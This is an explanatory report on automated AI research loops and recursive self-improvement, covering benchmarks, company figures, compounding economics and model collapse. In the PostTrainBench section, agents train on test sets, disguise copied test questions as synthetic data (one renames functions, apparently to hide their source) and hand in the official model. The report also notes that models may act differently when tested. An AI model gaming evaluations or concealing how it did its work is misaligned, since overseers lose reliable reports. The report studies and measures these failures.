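# Can AI research be automated without losing grounding, safety, diversity and human judgement?

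## What is an automated research loop?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Its basic unit is the automated research loop, in which AI agents propose a change to an AI system, test it, keep or reject it, and use the result to choose the next change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable models, all use their current models to help make the next ones. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI improves the process that produces AI, so that each generation helps to build the next. It is still unclear what else changes when a research loop raises a model's score. The loop could lose its grounding in outside evidence, make models less safe, keep trying variants of one idea, or produce work that people can no longer judge.

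I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, gave the classic version of the idea in a 1965 essay, where he argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found observers divided over whether today's practice is the start of that process or a change as ordinary as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

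### One turn of the loop

Suppose a team wants a small language model to get better at school mathematics and gives the job to an agent. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, for example to run code, and responds to what it observes. A model that would otherwise answer one question and stop becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop.

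The agent begins by reading the log of earlier attempts and their scores. Then it proposes a change. In this example the change would probably be to post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text and shapes its skills and behaviour. Perhaps the log shows many mistakes with fractions, and the agent proposes more worked examples of fractions. It writes the code that generates those examples, starts a training run and watches for crashes. The changed model then goes to the evaluator, the part of the loop that scores the quality of each candidate. Here the evaluator could be a script that compares answers with an answer key. In other loops it is a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person. If the score beats the previous best, the harness keeps the change, and otherwise discards it. The result goes into the log either way, and the agent reads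 the log again and tries something else.

The score on a particular list of sums is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. A process that selects hundreds of changes by their effect on the score will select some that raise it without improving that quality. The usual protection is a held-out test, which neither the system being improved nor the agent improving it sees during the work.

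Real loops can be simpler than this. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a test the company runs at every model release. It gives a Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Anthropic calls this a miniature research loop, which seems fair, since people set the goal and the measure before the loop starts.

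In another loop, from November 2026, a model directly edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model access to its 27 billion weights, along with graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. The researchers scored the results on 490 held-out mathematics problems. Eight sessions produced three submitted edits. The best raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the weakest raised it by half a point, too little to rule out luck. In an earlier version of the set-up, with no outside check before submission, the gain was 1.1 points. The findings come from one preprint on one model family and have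 no known replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

Each of those sessions also started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. This affects whether the process counts as "recursive". Wen (2026), in the survey preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, holds that repeated optimisation is recursive improvement only if a gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce later gains. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the field, adds that the change must last. Spending longer on a question may improve a model's answer, but it leaves the model unchanged for the next question.

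According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some developers use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any contribution of AI to model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The fully autonomous process has not begun, but the loose definition was met years ago, when engineers first used one generation of models to write code for the next.

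### Who checks the change, and against what

A different survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), has a more useful vocabulary. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 partly by who validates an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop process, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does with an assistant's suggestions. In a human-on-the-loop process, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, determines which changes are kept, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. A closed loop generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. The mathematics example is human-on-the-loop if someone inspects the final model before release, and closed if the winning model is deployed automatically.

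The same authors draw a line that they treat as more basic still. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery by which the loop judges improvement, and has no fixed outside anchor. Let the mathematics agent edit the answer key as well as the model, and a rising score could mean better mathematics or softer marking. Nothing inside the loop would tell the two apart. (How far one can trust different kinds of evaluator is a question of its own; Chen and colleagues put formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom.)

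These two distinctions are easy to confuse. A closed loop can still have its work checked by a fixed proof checker, and a person can approve every step of a loop that keeps rewriting its grading rubric. Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety stakes in closed loops that also modify their own evaluator, which lack both human approval and a fixed standard. They found few papers on such loops. Nearly all the literature they collected studies bounded improvement with people auditing the outcomes.

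That count deserves some caution, though the definitions do not depend on it. The survey is a preprint, and a single annotator classified the papers, mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, with corrections by hand. Only 139 of the papers concern automated research itself. The rest cover topics such as models that revise their own answers, train on their own data or improve an evaluator, plus a small group on theory and safety. About three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026, too recently for anyone to know which will hold up. Chen and colleagues also point out that outsiders see only what the leading companies publish about their practice, so the scarcity of closed loops in the papers is weak evidence about what those companies run internally.

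Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both ways of sorting loops take the objective as given. A loop can have a fixed evaluator and a careful human auditor and still optimize for a criterion that no longer fits what people want.

### Four properties a score can miss

Grounding is the extent to which a loop's decisions depend on evidence the loop did not produce. One could measure it as the share of keep-or-discard decisions that rest on such evidence, or monitor the gap between the loop's own score and a held-out one. Grounding erodes if, for example, a language model replaces the answer key for maths problems and the model in training learns to write solutions that this grader scores highly, whether or not they are correct. The score then rises without any improvement in the model's mathematics.

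Measuring safety takes two numbers. The first is how often a model behaves harmfully or exceeds its authority, compared with the model the loop started from, on a fixed set of tests that the loop does not optimise for. For example, a change that makes a model more persistent in finishing tasks could raise its capability score but also make it more likely to work around limits on its permissions. The second number is how well the test results predict behaviour outside the tests, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

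One can measure a loop's diversity by counting the distinct approaches it proposes and comparing that number with how many a group of human researchers tries on the same problem. A loop that always builds on its current best result may improve at every step while dropping lines of work that would have produced a few bad results before a good one.

Human judgement is the hardest of the four to define. A workable measure is how reliably people can tell sound results from unsound ones in the time they have, for instance when someone has planted errors for them to find. A loop can reduce this reliability through volume alone. As the score rises and the changes behind it accumulate, reviewers may start to approve changes they have not understood. Toner and colleagues expect heavy automation to have a similar effect, leaving people with fewer outputs they can follow and less time to review them.

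A team can add any of these measures to the score, and sometimes should. But the measure then becomes one more proxy that the loop selects for.

### How much of the work AI does now

The companies' figures count quite different things, and a large percentage on one measure can sit beside a small one on another.

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which says that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reach production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because its attribution has gaps and automatic generators, not people, produce some of the remaining lines. The share does not measure who decided what to build or how closely anyone supervised the writing. At Google, for example, Huxiu reports that AI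 writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) involved little human interaction.

Anthropic built a newer index to measure supervision directly, using internal work records that include Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work is fully autonomous.

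The levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, which broke the job of a frontier AI researcher into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks under close direction while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. So even the 26% of work that Claude leads is not closed-loop. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites better ones. The 26% is also a share of work rather than of progress, and it could be the routine part.

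In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern". The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The definition doesn't include a success rate, but OpenAI gave estimates in a report of 18 November, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Between March and October the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents still failed at about two in three of the longer tasks. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different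 tasks to delegate.

OpenAI's agents perform unevenly even within engineering. They complete 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that serves a finished model to users. The researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them said ideas had taken shape in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas.

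Some companies also publish counts of activity, which are weaker evidence of what the work achieves. In March 2026, the hours worked by agents at Anthropic passed those worked by its people, according to a company report cited in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The same report found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

All of these numbers come from the companies they describe. Toner and colleagues warned in January 2026 that the public evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. One outside investigation has appeared since then, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's conclusion that human researchers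 remain in control and that much of AI's effect on Anthropic's pace, which has roughly doubled, comes from their using it as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. However, Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication and, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than usual.

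## How much do these loops improve AI?

Counts of merged code and agents' working hours show how much work AI does at the laboratories, but not how much the models improve as a result. Researchers have measured improvement on set tasks, and the results vary widely. Agents have made some training code run dozens of times faster, but they mostly failed when researchers asked them to invent a method that beats the existing ones on a research problem.

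### Making code run faster

The best-known success is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. People give it a working program, mark the parts it may change and write a function that scores the result. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes edits. The system runs each edited program, keeps the high scorers in a database and shows some of them to Gemini as material for the next edits. One resulting program assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and, by Google's account, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another is a 23% faster version of a kernel, a low-level routine that runs constantly while Gemini trains. It cut Gemini's total training time by only 1% because the other parts of training take as long as before.

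In an April post, METR (2026) mentions two other systems with similar results. TTT-Discover also sped up kernels, and autoresearch sped up nanochat, a project for training a small chatbot. METR classes all of these as anecdotes.

Anthropic's training-code task, the miniature loop in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, has produced much bigger numbers. Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. This is good evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of work, but a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic can train Claude. The task runs on a CPU node, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, whereas laboratories train their models on specialised chips, with code that experts have presumably already optimised. That leaves less room for improvement. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues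 (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can be made at most twice as fast.

### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task closer to a laboratory's real work. Each agent receives a base model (a language model before any post-training) and must improve its score on one benchmark. The agent has ten hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, and can use the web, but it gets no starter code or training data. The researchers used seven benchmarks and four base models of up to about 4 billion parameters. They compared the agents' models with the official versions that each base model's developers had post-trained.

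In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the official versions. The agent's modest gain is less impressive than it seems, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, they average 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily, just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further probably requires harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or training on the outputs of a stronger model.

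Newer agents have done better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, averaged 36.5% on that model, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. It therefore closed about 79% of the gap between the base and official versions, while the best agent in March closed 36%. The comparison is rough because the March figure is an average over four base models.

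The average also hides a very uneven profile:

| Benchmark (Qwen3-4B, % score) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
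| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |

Agents do best on function calling, where a model mostly has to learn to produce a call in exactly the right form. By March, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max had trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on that benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison favors the agent because it spent its ten hours on one test, while Google wanted a model that could chat, write code and handle many languages safely.

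Another reason to be careful with the function-calling scores is that the public copy of that benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. Rank and colleagues had another language model audit every run for cheating, and gave any run it caught the base model's score. In one round of audits it raised 23 flags for contamination across five agents. Some agents trained directly on a test set. Others copied test questions into data they labelled synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied problems, apparently to hide where they came from. After repeated failures at training, an agent running Kimi K2.5 handed in the official model. Opus 4.6, the best performer, was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Because a flagged run counts as no improvement, the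 published averages understate what the agents could do honestly if the auditor caught all the cheating, but may overstate it if the auditor missed some.

### Catching up with human researchers

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as quickly as possible. People keep lowering the record, which provides a benchmark for AI agents.

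In *NanoGPT-Bench*, an evaluation by the company Intology, coding agents recovered 9.3% of the progress that humans had made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100s and no internet access. They spent most of their computing time adjusting hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a training run. Some reasoned about new algorithms but tended to avoid implementing them.

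Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, got a much higher figure in August 2026. It ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps and restricts changes mostly to the optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%.

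The 9.3% and 81.7% figures do not contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Prime Intellect also gave its agents up to eight days, and for most models it started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. The generation of the model seems to matter a great deal too. GPT-5.5, one of the older models in the August test, closed just 8.1% of the gap.

GPT-5.5 had looked far stronger in May, when agents running it and agents running Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Opus reached 2,930. The agents made about 10,000 training runs with roughly 100 human interventions, and they could read other contestants' submissions. When Prime Intellect required them to use novel ideas, they could not improve the record. In August it cut off internet access, partly to stop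 agents fixating on existing submissions, and again no run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or an artefact of the contest.

METR had a similar view of the public contest in April. Four records credited an agent alongside a human, and METR judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow".

Agents can also be compared with people on cost. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR put their horizons at between zero and $3,000. Agents may therefore be more cost-effective only for the first few thousand dollars. METR calls these runs preliminary.

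In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents a task less like tuning and more like research. They took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring code and the older methods it had beaten. The agent had to invent something better on one chip in at most 24 hours. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In one run, though, it beat the original paper's solution. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the additional tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. Even if the percentages are out of date, there may still be a gap between what an agent can achieve once and what it achieves reliably.

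### Why some tasks go so much better

The speed of feedback explains much of why these loops work better on some tasks than on others. A timing test gives an exact answer in minutes, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts. In *ResearchGym*, an experiment could take much of the day, and agents wasted their time by giving up early, sticking with weak hypotheses and losing track of parallel experiments. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar difference between tasks in the companies' own safety documents. Models generally beat people who get 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems. Chen and colleagues' survey found that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the evaluator is most rigorous.

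These loops also work better when the answer is already in the literature. Every agent in *PostTrainBench* relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then put its effort into the data and settings. This is enough to teach a model a format, but it seems much less effective for competition mathematics or creative writing.

When agents find the same ideas, their results differ because some run experiments better than others. Scores in the speedrun vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Prime Intellect found that weaker models dropped a promising idea after one bad seed, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. The instructions slightly overestimated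 the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it instead of trusting the estimate. Those runs cluster near the top of the results.

### Harness or model?

In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one called OpenCode. Since untrained base models score 7.5%, the change of harness wiped out nearly the whole gain. But Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in Claude Code and OpenCode, and Qwen3 Max, a weaker model, got nowhere in Claude Code, finishing at 7.4%. A good harness seems to be necessary for some models and sufficient for none. (Most of these pairings rest on a single run.)

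The speedrun results suggest that the model matters more than the harness. Within the same Claude Code harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro closed 12.3% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and Fable 5 closed 81.7%. Kimi K3 got 44 steps further in Prime Intellect's harness than in its native one, but two runs of the same model in the same harness can easily differ by that much.

The division between harness and model may not last. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several harness changes that raised *PostTrainBench* results, such as an organised tree of past attempts at preparing data, or explicit workflows for planning and logging. The RSI-Dojo project generates post-training tasks and collects records of agents attempting them, so that developers can train post-training skills into the model.

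### Do the gains compound?

Suppose the first round of a loop adds 10 points to some measure of capability, and each later round adds 0.7 times as much as the one before. The gains run 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on, and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points. At a ratio of 1, every round adds 10 points, and above 1, growth accelerates. After three rounds the totals would be about 22 points at a ratio of 0.7, 30 at a ratio of 1 and 33 at a ratio of 1.1, so it would be hard to tell steady growth from accelerating growth after a few noisy rounds.

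The benchmarks above do not measure this ratio. They show a fixed agent working on one problem until its progress slows, and some slowing is expected. None of the small models these experiments produced ran the next round.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole circuit. Their question is whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In their basic model, it would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

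1. the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms become more efficient for a given growth in research effort;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

They set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. That makes the third quantity 6.5, so the product passes 1 if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more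 productive.

Their best evidence suggests less. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a little under 0.6, which corresponds roughly to the 0.7 in the example.

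Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2% to 4% per point. The 15% threshold depends on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly growth for the entire training process. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and they believe the return has been rising. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not happening yet but could in the near future, which seems about as strong a claim as the data can support.

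Computing power could hold the ratio down even if AI researchers become excellent, because they would still need chips to test their ideas. If more research labour can substitute for compute, for example by choosing experiments better, a large number of AI researchers could keep making progress on a fixed supply of chips. If labour and compute only work together, the extra researchers would have to wait for machines. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this with data on AI companies' spending and staff, and got conflicting results. Labour readily replaces compute in one version of their model, but hardly does so in the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest models. The Cunningham paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that a laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare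 the results, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of resources, and AI is good at improving only the second. Cutting that stage's use to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to a tenth again saves only another 4.5, and the loop stalls until AI learns to improve the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check, so AI might improve quickly at optimising code but slowly at work that is harder to check. More capable models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a slower loop that counteracts the stalling.

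Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, while METR estimated in its November investigation that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The two findings may cover different periods or different kinds of progress. Even a lasting doubling would not show that gains compound. In the example, it would raise the first round from 10 points to 20, but at a ratio of 0.7 the total would still level off at about 67.

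## How much outside evidence does a loop need?

Even shrinking gains improve a model, but a loop can also make a model worse, most simply by training it on its own output. Each round of training loses a little information about the original data, which the loop can't recover without another source.

### Why copies of copies degrade

Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question are of an unusual kind, and a loop trains the next model on a sample of 100 answers. Each sampled answer has a 99% chance of being an ordinary one, so the chance that all 100 are ordinary is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that learns exactly the mix in a sample with no unusual answers will never give one. Later models won't either, because each is trained only on the previous model's answers. If the sample does include an unusual answer, there is a similar risk of losing that kind in the next round.

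If 10 of the 100 examples come fresh from the original source each round, the loss is no longer permanent. The chance that at least one of those ten is the unusual kind is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. So the unusual answer has at least that chance of being in the training data in any round, and after a loss it takes about ten rounds on average to return.

Numbers lose their spread in much the same way. Suppose we draw m values from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new curve to them, draw the next m values from that curve, and repeat. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. That curve is centred on the sample's own average, which the values lie slightly closer to than the true average, so each fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/m. After n rounds, the expected variance is the original times (1 − 1/m)^n. With 100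 values per round and 100 rounds, that is again about 37% of the original.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with corrected estimates, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed. The corrected estimates are right on average, but their errors multiply across generations. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting value, even though the two changes average to zero. When the loop samples from distinct kinds of answers, it eventually produces only one kind, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share.

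Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, called this process "model collapse" and also tested it on a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained the model on a standard text collection, used it to write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this for several generations. Later models still learned part of the task, but they predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote text that the original model never would have. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason for the difference. More recently, *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that unchecked self-training made surface markers more common while complex sentence structure disappeared.

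### Keeping the real data

These loops throw away the old data each round, which a developer has little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse doesn't occur if synthetic data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a version of this for linear regression, where the error grows without limit if each round replaces the data, but almost surely doesn't if the data accumulate.

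In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a loop that refits the bell curve to all the data collected so far. If the loop starts with 100 real values, the curve's expected variance never drops below 98% of the true variance, however many generated values the loop adds. Replacing the data each round instead reduced the expected variance to 37% after 100 rounds.

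That loop no longer degrades, but it can't gain any information about the source beyond what its first 100 values contained, and it may use even those poorly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating a lot of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on the real data.

The loop needs fresh evidence to keep learning, and Turgeman and Tirer give an exact condition for their model. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's share of the whole pool, adds up to infinity over the rounds. Any fixed real share is enough, even 1%, and the real values don't need to be marked as real. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly, for example like 1/log t after t rounds with batches of equal size, though 1/√t would be too fast.

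However, a loop that converges in the limit may still be too slow to be useful. Progress slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic. When 10% of each batch is real, halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many when most of the data is real.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, was much more pessimistic, at least in the January version of the preprint. Zenil argues that recursive self-improvement requires a system to rely more and more on its own output, so that the share of outside data tends to zero, and that such a system must degenerate. In a fully closed loop, each model gets information about the world only from its predecessor's output, so it can't contain more of that information than its predecessor did. It also trains on a finite sample of that output, which tends to miss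 rare cases. When some outside data remains but its share keeps shrinking, it corrects the model less and less while every round adds new error, so the model drifts away from the truth.

The argument for drift assumes that the errors stay the same size from round to round. In the loop that Turgeman and Tirer studied, each new batch and its errors count for less as the pool grows, so a slowly vanishing share of outside evidence can be enough. Zenil also assumes that the model learns by imitating samples, but the preprint makes an exception where a formal, executable environment supplies the truth. That exception covers a good deal of automated research. When an agent times a piece of code, for example, the measurement comes from the computer rather than the model. The collapse results therefore matter most for loops that generate their own training data or use another model to score their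 output.

### Which evaluators can a loop rely on?

An evaluator can bring in outside evidence even when a model writes all the training data, since it can throw out the bad examples. How much this helps depends on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank the main types by reliability:

1. Formal proof checkers accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A loop can run against one indefinitely without accepting a false proof, although someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended.
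2. Executed tests reliably show whether a program works on the cases tested, but a program can pass and still be wrong. Tests are weaker when a model writes them for its own code, because the same misunderstanding can shape both.
3. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades essays, are limited by their own competence. In one well-known comparison they agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they were biased towards longer answers and towards their own.
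4. A model's own confidence, or the agreement among several of its answers, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game. Rewarding confidence reinforces the mistakes that the model is most sure of.

The less reliable evaluators cover more tasks. A model's confidence can be used to score any output, including a research proposal, which a proof checker can't grade. So the tasks that most need a good evaluator often have only a poor one, and optimising against it makes reward hacking more likely.

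The survey's link between reliable evaluators and successful loops is a pattern observed across the literature, "not a measured law". A loop with a sound evaluator can still be unstable. Chen and colleagues cite a model trained on code with genuine pass-or-fail tests, whose success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero.

### Ten rounds of self-criticism

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested the weakest kind of evaluator by asking three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to improve their own answers repeatedly. It ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences the model only criticised its previous answer, and in the other half it also got one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact.

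Without the check, the answers soon stopped changing much. The average edit distance between successive answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. With the check, the distance was 28% higher just after round three than just before it.

These figures measure changes in wording, and a model that already has the right answer ought to stop changing it. Adding new information to the conversation is also likely to change the next answer, whether or not it improves it. Accuracy on arithmetic and code is more useful evidence, and it stayed flat or fell slightly in the sequences without a check. DeVilling doesn't report a matching gain in accuracy from the check, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they say the study shows that a single check restores progress. The effect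 also varied a lot between sequences, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main criterion for a plateau.

The models are old and the study has a single author, but its accuracy result fits earlier work. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and others that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse when they try. Self-criticism seems to help more with style, or with explicit constraints that the model can reread.

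### When self-play collapses

In self-play, a model writes the problems as well as the answers. This could give a loop an endless supply of training data, but it also means that errors can enter through the problems.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested where outside evidence has to enter such a loop. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in two roles. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

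When the gate is on, the computer runs each program twice and admits the problem to the training data only if the program works and prints the same output both times. The rewards can also use outside evidence, by comparing the solver's answers with the real output. Without that comparison, the solver gives 16 answers and each is rewarded according to how many of the others match it, while the proposer's reward depends on the output it supplied for its own program.

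The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, its accuracy was about 14% for Python and 53% for the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python (%) | Artificial language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 71 | 61 |
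| On | real output | agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | own claim | real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

The gate mattered far more than the rewards. With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself still improved from 14% to 67% on Python. The gate ensured that the problems had correct answers but never gave the solver those answers. Presumably the model had learned enough Python in its initial training that its most common answer was right fairly often.

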